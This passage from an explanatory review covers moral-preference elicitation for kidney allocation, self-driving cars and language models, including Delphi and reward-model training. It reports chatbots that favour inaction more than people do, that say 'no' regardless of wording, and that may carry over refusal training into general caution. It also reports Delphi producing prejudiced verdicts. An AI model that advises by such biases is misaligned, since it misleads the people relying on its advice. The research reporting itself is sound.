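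The sizes of the scores mattered much less than their order. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed, even though the new numbers can reverse some choices. With the original scores, a patient from the top of the table and one from the bottom total 1.003 and beat two young light drinkers with skin cancer, who total 0.472. With the evenly spaced numbers, the first pair totals 1.993 and loses to the second, which totals 1.998. Such reversals evidently made little difference overall.

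A bias in the survey would therefore cause most harm by swapping two kinds of patient in the ranking. According to the formula, even the two kinds with the closest scores in the table split respondents about 60 to 40, so a bias would have to change about ten answers in a hundred to swap them. Cognitive load probably has a smaller average effect than that, but the short deadline in Frank and colleagues' first study changed 15 in a hundred. A real exchange would also have patients aged 52 and 55, whose scores would be much closer together, so a smaller bias could swap them.

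Chang and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't rank patients: a lottery among the best sets of matches. The odds would be as fair as possible, for example by maximizing the lowest chance any patient has of being matched. In the example with three pairs, each type B patient would have a one-half chance. In their simulations of an exchange over time, fairer selection could shorten waiting times, and simply shuffling the pairs before each run worked about as well.

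### Excluded features and their stand-ins

Freedman and colleagues worried that a system trained on human choices would learn racial and gender biases that people themselves reject. To prevent this, they used only features that more respondents wanted to include than to exclude, which ruled out race. Respondents never learned a patient's race, so they could not deliberately favour one race over another, and the model has no weight for it. The people Keswani and colleagues interviewed would probably approve, since almost all of them volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count.

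Freedman and colleagues admit that the safeguard only partly solves the problem, and that "more subtle and hidden forms of bias" may remain. A permitted feature can carry information about an excluded one. Criminal record, for instance, passed their acceptability test, with nine mentions for and four against, though it was not popular enough to reach the second survey. Some of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees objected to using it because existing systemic biases would then affect who gets a kidney.

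In an invented example, two racial groups behave alike, but the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily. As a result, 20 per cent of that group and 10 per cent of the other have a criminal record. The exchange breaks ties in favour of patients without a record and tosses a coin if both or neither have one. In a tie between one patient from each group, the patient from the heavily policed group wins with probability

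0.80 × 0.10 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.45.

The other patient wins 55 per cent of the time, although the exchange does not record race. A stand-in for race can also work against a majority group. Skin cancer, which Freedman and colleagues did include, is far more common in people with light skin, so lowering the scores of patients who have had it would mostly affect white patients.

Respondents use stand-ins too, as when eight of the 20 interviewees treated age as a sign of how long a patient would live after the transplant. A rule that treats their answers as a preference for youth will count against a 70-year-old in excellent health, even if these respondents cared only about the years gained. Later kidney surveys avoid this mistake by asking about those years directly.

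An exchange has to know its patients' race to check whether a feature is acting as a proxy for it. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) goes further and proposes a criterion that balances the chances of selection within protected groups. The algorithm then has to use the information that the safeguard keeps out.

### When the same person answers differently

Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered in 10 to 18 per cent of their answers when controversial kidney choices were repeated. In the larger of their two studies, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. The response times do not support carelessness as an explanation. On the pair that split participants 53 to 47, people took an average of 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer and 13.7 seconds when they gave the other one. Discarding the fastest answers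 would not have made the data more consistent.

The number of differences between the patients did not explain the changes either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, and people gave their usual answer 99 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found a better predictor by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and measuring the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, participants with a wider gap were more consistent (a correlation of 0.43). In their study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when this gap was narrower and, less strongly, when people took longer to answer.

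Boerstler and colleagues stress that these are correlations, but they fit the model well. Under the model, someone who gives two patients nearly equal scores should pick each about half the time. A designer cannot simply leave out close choices, because these choices reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. About half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions may come from fitting models to so few answers, because even for simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models for different sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

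How much does such wavering matter once a designer combines everyone's answers? Boerstler and colleagues argue that it makes the 53 per cent majority hard to trust, since participants gave their usual answer to that pair only 86.4 per cent of the time. But suppose that everyone wavers equally often, whichever patient they usually choose. If a share s of people usually picks the first patient, then

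0.864s + 0.136(1 − s) = 0.529,

which gives s ≈ 0.54. The wavering has shrunk the majority by about one percentage point without reversing it. Recruiting more people would make the 53 per cent figure more precise but would not restore the missing point. Asking each person several times and counting their usual answer would. The majority is uncertain mainly because 52 participants are so few, which gives it a margin of error of about 14 points.

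A systematic lean is more dangerous. If some feature of the survey moved a net three answers in a hundred towards the second patient, the majority would switch to that patient, and adding respondents would not correct this, for the reasons given in the discussion of the Moral Machine. Repeating the question does not help either, because Boerstler and colleagues varied only the layout between sessions. Any influence from the wording or the choice of features was present every time, so respondents could answer consistently and still share a bias.

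Respondents' answers about skin cancer may be biased. Freedman and colleagues suggest that whoever sets real priorities should be able to ask an expert about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. If most respondents overestimated the danger, they would have given these patients too low a priority in every session. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents the true prognosis and comparing the two halves' answers.

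Instability in people's answers can also bias the results if many people simplify their choices in the same way. Of the 404 participants in Keswani and colleagues' study, 196 belonged to groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. If tiredness was the cause, a long survey would give too little weight to the features that tired people ignore.

### Thresholds, points and changes of mind

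The Bradley-Terry model can give each feature a weight, so that every extra dependant adds the same amount to a patient's priority. Few of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or some other non-linear rule for a feature's value. One would not distinguish between patients with one child and patients with two, reasoning that a child who loses a parent suffers enormously in either case. Others counted dependants only if they were young. Several compared patients on one main feature and considered the next only if the patients were close on the first.

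Four interviewees changed their minds about a feature while explaining their reasons. One first said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life. A survey that records only final answers would not capture these changes.

Background information given in interviews can also influence everyone at once. The interviewers explained that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and four interviewees then gave weight to waiting time only when it fell within that range. They might well have used a different range if they had heard a different figure.

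Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. Yet when the researchers described five ways of deciding, many interviewees said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to their own, though they could not give exact weights. People's explanations may also differ from what influenced their choices. The interviews are good evidence that simple models misdescribe people's reasoning, but three comparisons per person are too few to show how often the models get the choices wrong.

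The evidence on prediction is mixed. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) presents models that learn people's own decision rules for kidney choices and predict those choices as well as other models or better. But *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear model correctly predicted 75.8 per cent of people's answers to new questions. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in words, the linear model was right 82.3 per cent of the time, while language models that read those explanations were right at most 79.2 per cent of the time.

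### Asking about the system instead of two patients

A person may choose the younger patient in every pair and still object to a system in which older patients seldom get a kidney. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable, because what they require in one case depends on what the rule does in others. They prove that no number of answers about individual cases could reveal the most strongly inseparable priorities. Freedman and colleagues, for example, did not ask their respondents whether one kind of patient should find a match nearly twice as often as another.

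Flanigan and Si also criticise forcing people to choose when they feel torn. Someone with two strong, conflicting priorities may answer arbitrarily, and a model will treat the answer as a preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. An exchange could settle such cases by lottery, which would at least avoid presenting an arbitrary answer as a moral judgement.

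Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare pairs of imaginary heart transplant systems by their overall results. These included years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, and transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, people from economically distressed communities and people who were biologically hard to match. Respondents could answer that a comparison was too close to call, and the method needed about 40 answers per person. On average, they gave 37 per cent of the weight to years of life gained, 28 per cent to survival on the waiting list, and about 10 per cent to each disadvantaged group's transplant rate.

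The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a policy that fit these weights. In a simulation based on 2019 records, compared with current American policy, it raised the average gain from 4.5 to 10.1 years of life per donor and the transplant rate for patients from distressed communities from 58.8 to 66.2 per cent. This approach deals with stand-ins more openly than leaving features out, since respondents can see how a policy affects a disadvantaged group and decide how much they care.

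The method does not protect against bias in the respondents' answers. The respondents came from academic communities, and the researchers dropped those who did not finish. The researchers report that their policy achieved 95 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 66 per cent for current policy, but they measured both by the respondents' average weights. The policy would still score 95 per cent if those weights were biased.

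## Language models trained on human moral judgements

A language model can learn from judgements about anything people can put into words, whereas the car and kidney systems learned from choices between two described outcomes. Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, returns a short verdict on any situation a user types in. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on about 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Delphi classed "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

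Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn about morality less directly. Their developers train them on large amounts of text and then adjust them, partly according to which replies people prefer. Researchers have found some moral biases that are stronger in chatbots than in people, and others that people hardly have.

### How Delphi learned from the crowd

Jiang and colleagues call their collection of judgements the Commonsense Norm Bank. About nine tenths of it comes from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations. Much of the source material came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports that the crowdworkers were mainly educated, white and American.

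Delphi started as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had already trained a version of it, called UNICORN, to answer common-sense questions, and Jiang and colleagues trained that version further on the Norm Bank. The usual method for this last step is to adjust the model so that it gives the recorded judgement j of each situation s the highest possible probability, which means maximising

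log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N).

If 70 per cent of crowdworkers call an action rude and 30 per cent call it okay, training favours a model that gives those answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model therefore learns the crowd's opinions together with anything that swayed them. Delphi also has no list of weighted features, so nobody can remove gender from it the way the designers of a voting system for cars can delete gender from their list.

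On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and, in a later test, 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. All three models are now several generations old, so these comparisons are dated. Delphi's result with far less training data is still informative. It reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements, so it must have drawn heavily on what T5 and UNICORN had already learned.

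The score measures agreement with the crowd, including any prejudices the crowdworkers shared, so LaCroix's objection to moral benchmarks applies to it.

Members of the public soon got answers from Delphi that few crowdworkers would have defended. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and as wasteful only at $15 billion. Users could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and Delphi's website carried a disclaimer within days. In an example from Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable.

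These failures probably have different causes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that a model built on crowdsourced morality can pick up the "systemic, shared prejudices" of the crowdworkers, which a larger crowd of similar people would not remove. The verdicts on robots and cyborgs look more like accidents of word association, which no survey of human opinion would have produced. A prejudiced verdict could come from the crowdworkers or from T5's earlier training text, and it is impossible to tell which from the verdict alone.

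### Predicting a judgement and giving one

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the project as a whole. Jiang and colleagues had presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues reply that a system answering "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do. A description of a population should include its conflicting opinions, but a source of guidance that did so would contradict itself.

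Talat and colleagues' second argument is that average opinion cannot stand in for ethics. At best, Delphi approximates the opinions of the people who supplied its data. Moral norms change because some people dissent from the accepted ones and argue with everyone else, and a model fitted to the opinions of one moment leaves out that process. The model also cannot be held accountable for its verdicts, so it is unclear who would be responsible if somebody acted on a bad one.

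Other criticisms are about the data. Some of Delphi's verdicts are not moral judgements. It called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The situations are also short texts without context. Talat and colleagues cite the virtual-reality experiments of Francis and colleagues as evidence that people may choose differently when they experience a dilemma than when they read about it. The judgements Delphi learned from people reading about situations may therefore differ from the choices people would make in them.

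In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues address several of these points. They describe Delphi more modestly as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants", and release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. They defend the mixture of moral and social rules by citing psychologists who see no coherent boundary between the two. They also argue that learning from examples leaves researchers less room to impose their own values than writing principles would. For the shared prejudices, they turn to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in people's judgements of cases and later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi supplies only the first half of this method.

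The modest claim that a model predicts people's moral judgements answers the charge of confusing description with prescription only if users see it. If the output is just "it's wrong", readers can't tell whose opinion it is, so they can't weigh it as they could "Most American crowdworkers would call this wrong". Rawls also restricted his procedure to considered judgements, and collecting a very large number of judgements does not make them considered.

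### From raters' comparisons to a chatbot

In the most common form of preference training, a rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score r. The standard assumption is that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney surveys again, with r as the logarithm of the earlier score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, while a penalty discourages it from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If this adjustment runs to completion, then for any two replies

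new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

A small β can make a chatbot favour one kind of reply much more strongly than its raters did. Suppose, as an invented example, that 55 per cent of raters prefer a reply that advises doing nothing over one that advises acting. The difference in reward is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, a β of 1 would make it advise inaction 55 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that advice. With a β of 0.1, the odds would be e^2.0, or about 7.4 to 1, and it would advise inaction 88 per cent of the time. These figures assume that training reaches its ideal result, but real training stops short of it.

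Hurry, fatigue and emotion could all affect the comparisons. A rater without time to read two long replies might judge them by length, confident tone or opening words. A tired rater might choose at random, which would shrink the gaps in reward between replies without changing their order. A habit shared by hurried raters, such as always preferring the more cautious reply, could reverse the order.

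Asking raters to compare replies offers some protection against the effects of their moods. A rater in a bad mood may think less of both replies, but if the mood lowers both scores equally, the difference does not change. A mood that makes comforting replies more attractive than demanding ones would still affect the result.

The experiments on load and deadlines cannot show how large such effects are, because their participants judged dilemmas rather than advice about them from people or machines. Someone who would act in an emergency may still prefer a chatbot that recommends caution, so raters' comparisons reflect the kind of advice they like as well as their moral opinions. A developer could measure the effect of hurry directly by giving a random half of raters a deadline, training a separate reward model on each half's comparisons, and comparing the scores the two models give to the same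 replies.

### A stronger preference for doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how a representative sample of 285 Americans and four chatbots responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The chatbots were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes 13 of the dilemmas as moral, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or expose unethical practices at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for example, whether to save water in a drought.

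In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than the participants and usually endorsed inaction. This held whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules does not explain it.

In the nine other dilemmas, the models appeared more altruistic than people, but figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that some of this was a preference for leaving things as they were. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as changing what one was doing to help others, but they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

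A second experiment, with 474 people, found another bias: most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. 404 Media illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, which means staying on the call, but also answer "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, which means leaving it.

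A consistent respondent who says "no" to leaving 80 per cent of the time should say "no" to staying the other 20 per cent. The two shares should add up to 1, so the bias can be measured as

P(no to leaving) + P(no to staying) − 1.

If the shares are 80 and 50 per cent, the excess is 0.30, and the respondent stays on the call in 65 per cent of cases on average across the two wordings. This average removes the lean towards "no", but it does not show whether the remaining preference for staying is omission bias or a belief that the call matters more. To find out, a researcher has to change what happens by default. If the call has not started and the person is already talking to the roommate, doing nothing means helping. A respondent who still favours inaction now chooses the roommate over the call.

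Cheung and colleagues repeated the test with 491 people and with everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. Switching between the two wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media, while the four models' biases ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The lean towards "no" is harder to defend in a moral code than omission bias, since few people think the right choice depends on whether a question says "stay" or "leave".

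### Amplification without inheritance

Cheung and colleagues conclude that the models' strong omission and yes-no biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". In their fourth study, they tested whether the models had copied an omission bias from human writing by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to continue text. Another had been trained further as a chatbot, and a third, Centaur, had been trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed the strong biases.

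Centaur is a more useful comparison than a model that has only been pretrained, which is not built to answer questions and may answer so erratically that a bias is hidden. Centaur was trained further on people's answers to experimental questions and still lacked the two strong biases. So neither further training nor learning from human choices automatically produces them. Something specific to making a chatbot seems to be responsible, at least in this family of models.

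It is less clear which part of chatbot training is responsible. That training can combine example replies, raters' comparisons and the company's own rules about harmful requests. Raters may share a slight preference for cautious advice, which training could amplify as in the β example. Or a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may have learned to say "no" more generally. Comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations, and other biases may well come from pretraining.

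Whatever its exact cause, this bias arises by a different route from the one Frank and colleagues warned about, in which a machine picks up people's own biases and better survey conditions would help. The bias was larger in the chatbots than in a representative sample of people, and the version trained on human decisions did not have it. Collecting calmer and better-informed answers to dilemmas would not reduce a bias that enters when people rate the replies or when the company decides what a good reply is.

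Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies is not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees one reply at a time cannot tell that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently, because noticing this requires comparing the two answers.

### Tests of newer models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of omission bias from 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

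Across eight models, the share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the share was 49 per cent for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11 per cent for the large one. For another five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, the share was between 6 and 25 per cent.

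Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas likely to expose the bias, so these rates do not describe ordinary moral questions. They had a language model answer each dilemma as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral thinker, and kept those on which the five answers clearly disagreed. The eight models' average rate was 30 per cent on the selected dilemmas and 12 per cent on the rejected ones. The test had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the newer models are still more biased than people.

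It also has a weakness that the work of Cheung and colleagues reveals. Inaction is the answer "no" in both versions of every dilemma, so a model that strongly tended to answer "no", whether or not that meant inaction, would get the same score as one with a true omission bias.

Instructions to reason had mixed effects. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30 to 14 per cent, but the rate of double "yes" answers, which are just as inconsistent, rose from 6 to 14 per cent. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best case against it raised the double "no" rate to 40 per cent, and asking the models to imagine the reversed situation raised it to 57 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model settles on an answer early, it uses the remaining steps to justify that answer.

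Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates three influences that such tests mix together. When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?", it may favour the verdict of approval, the word "yes" or whichever option is listed first. Huang varied these independently over 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at various levels of reasoning. Each influence has a score from −1 to +1. A word score of −1 would mean that a model always said "no", and a negative position score means that it tends to choose the last option. A positive verdict score means that it tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, approving when asked if it approves and opposing when asked if it opposes.

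| Model, reasoning off | Apparent yes-no bias | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models appear to have a very large bias, but nearly all of it comes from the word used for the answer and its place on the page. Their scores are based on incomplete data because some answers were unusable. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test with reworded questions, yet it favours affirmative verdicts more strongly than any other model in the study. Huang could detect this only by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, because in a yes-or-no question a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" could cancel out.

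All 23 combinations of model and reasoning level showed at least one such influence. The main analysis used 18 dilemmas and many comparisons were made, so a few of the smaller influences could be due to chance, but scores like −0.70 and +0.42 could not. More reasoning often reduced these influences. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting had only small scores. However, more reasoning did not remove every influence in every model, and newer models were not consistently better than older ones. A developer cannot correct for a general lean towards "no", because some models lean the other way.

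Huang got the most practical result by dropping the answer options, letting the models state their decisions in their own words, and having other models classify the replies. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies and never assigned the same one to opposite sides. The decisions also had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings the models gave on numerical scales. So the models have fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas, but a single yes-or-no question can measure them inaccurately.

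### Putting the Moral Machine's crashes to chatbots

Sensitivity to format also affects the studies that give language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like the website's visitors, the models broadly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but they tended to be more uncompromising. Visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. A chatbot that did so every time would rank the two groups in the same order, but it would turn the visitors' preference into a rule with no exceptions.

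Preference training could also produce this. If three quarters of raters favour one reply, the reward gap is ln 3. With a β of 0.5, a chatbot that started out evenly divided would give that reply nine times in ten. However, Takemoto did not test the cause.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' preferences in these crashes sometimes differed greatly from people's, and that the same model had different preferences in different languages. So two people who ask a chatbot the same question in different languages might get different advice.

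Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, doubt that such studies measured moral preferences. They found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers considerably, and concluded that the earlier findings "cannot be upheld". The Moral Machine randomizes the positions of its pictures, and tests of chatbots need to randomize both positions and labels.

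Asking people and machines the same questions is not a fair comparison if the wording affects them differently. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, published in January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered in earlier research. The main analysis kept the wording the same to allow a direct comparison, despite the risk of position and label effects, and supplementary tests checked for those effects.

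The classic trolley cases have a similar problem. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each case 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. This resembles Greene's link between controlled reasoning and utilitarian choices, but the two models also differ in other ways. The utilitarian answer was "yes" in both cases, so a weaker lean towards "no" in o1-mini could explain some of the gap.

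### When people follow the machine

Researchers who collect moral judgements now also need to consider whether discussing such questions with a chatbot has influenced their respondents. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's answers can change people's own. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups of about 41, and each person answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas.

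One group answered the dilemmas alone. Another joined a video call with six actors posing as participants, who all gave the same scripted answers, most of them before the real participant answered. A third group heard answers from what they believed was an AI system, and a fourth also heard the AI give a sentence or two of reasons. The AI was actually recordings in a synthetic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what the researchers expected people to think.

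Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as distance from a reference answer, so a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.12 for people facing the human majority, 1.23 for those who heard the AI's reasons and 1.56 for those who heard only its answers. The AI was significantly more influential when it gave reasons. The difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority was not significant, and they call the two functionally equivalent. The groups are too small to support that claim, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.19 to 0.40, and the upper end is nearly as large as the 0.44 difference between the human majority and the AI without reasons.

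A second difference matters more for surveys. Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, which suggests that people were often going along with the others. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6 per cent did. People who had adopted the AI's view wrote it down as their own, so a researcher reading the forms could not tell that it came from the AI.

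The experiment did not follow people up, so the influence may have faded within a day. The paper is also unclear about its reference answers. It says they came from the group that answered alone, but it counts closeness to them as conformity to scripts meant to contradict that group. The scores are more reliable for ranking the conditions than for showing how many answers changed. Because the AI followed a script, the experiment does not show whether a real chatbot's omission bias spreads to its users, which Maier described to Dolan as an open question.

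If it does spread, it would be a shared bias, because many respondents ask the same few chatbots. The influence could also build up over time. Suppose people have an omission bias of h on their own and take over a fraction w of the bias in the chatbots they use, and suppose training multiplies the bias in the data by g. The bias in each new round of data is then

b_new = h + w·g·b_old,

which settles at h/(1 − wg) as long as wg is below 1. With an h of 5 percentage points and a g of 3, the bias settles at about 7 points if people take over a tenth of the chatbots' bias, and at 12.5 points if they take over a fifth. If they took over a third or more, it would keep growing until something else limited it.

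These values are invented. Nobody could estimate w just by asking respondents whether a chatbot had influenced them. Venerina and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice but underestimated its effect on them. It would be better to give a randomly chosen half of respondents a chatbot's advice before they answer, then compare the two halves. But the half without advice would still include people who had already formed their opinions with a chatbot's help, so surveys from before chatbots were common may become a valuable baseline.

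## Filtering or overruling public judgements

When researchers find that hurry, mood or wording swayed the answers to a moral survey, someone has to decide what to do with them. Lawmakers may also find a preference unacceptable even when people hold it calmly and sincerely. Institutions have dealt with public opinion in different ways. A German commission of experts wrote rules for self-driving cars and rejected a preference that most people seem to share. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had voted on.

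### The German rules for automated driving

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, the president of the country's main motoring club and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts and took test drives. The transport ministry (BMVI) published their 20 rules in June 2017 in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*.

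Under Rule 7, a car must accept harm to animals or property if that is the only way to prevent injury to people. The commission knew that this could go wrong, since damage to property might cause an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases. The public appears to agree with the rule, since sparing humans over pets was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine.

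Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender or physical condition. This conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young, which prevailed in about three out of four of the website's age scenarios. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and forbids people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who don't. However, under the rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and Awad and colleagues noted that a government that adopted this option would have strong public support.

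The commission's reasoning about the number of victims is not entirely consistent. It cited a 2006 judgment by the Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others because doing so treats them as mere instruments. But it also argued that programming a car is different, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk, and suggested that software that minimises casualties might be justified in the same way if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It admitted it had reached no consensus on cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many will die.

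The equal-risk test helps to explain why favouring the young is different from saving more people. In an invented example, everyone has a yearly risk of 10 in a million of dying in a crash, and software that minimises casualties lowers it to 8 for all. Giving priority to the young might lower children's risk to 6 but leave old people's at 10, so the old would gain nothing from the software. A defender could reply that everyone who is old was once young, so the rule treats people alike over a whole life. That equal treatment requires the rule to have been in force for a lifetime. People who were already old when it began would get lower priority without having benefited from the rule when they were young.

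The commission overruled people's preference for sparing children because it held that the state must not rank lives. That preference may well be sincere, and the commission did not argue that the people who hold it had been hurried, confused or misled, so a better survey would not have resolved the disagreement.

German law adopted part of the code. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), required self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weight those lives by personal features. The explanatory memorandum lists age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples and credits the commission. Parliament passed the bill on 20 May 2021, and the amendments in the Bundesrat's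 *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) left this ban unchanged.

The act took effect in July 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, call it the first national framework for cars that drive without a human at the wheel in defined conditions. Lütge had been a member of the commission. The act contains neither the commission's ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the larger number. A 2022 decree added that a car must not put its occupants' safety ahead of other people's. German law therefore takes a firm position on age, which contradicts public opinion. It leaves open whether to save the larger number, on which the public largely agrees but the commission did not.

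Some scholars want the public to have more say. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue in a book that the people have to decide whom cars should save. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, calls this "a hard pill to swallow". In a sense Germans did decide, since their elected parliament voted on the ban, but it voted on a general principle rather than choosing between crash victims.

### Voting on principles

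Anthropic's experiment also asked the public for principles, but it built the code from their answers. It used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model applies a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", to choose between two possible replies. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. The full list of principles is the model's constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

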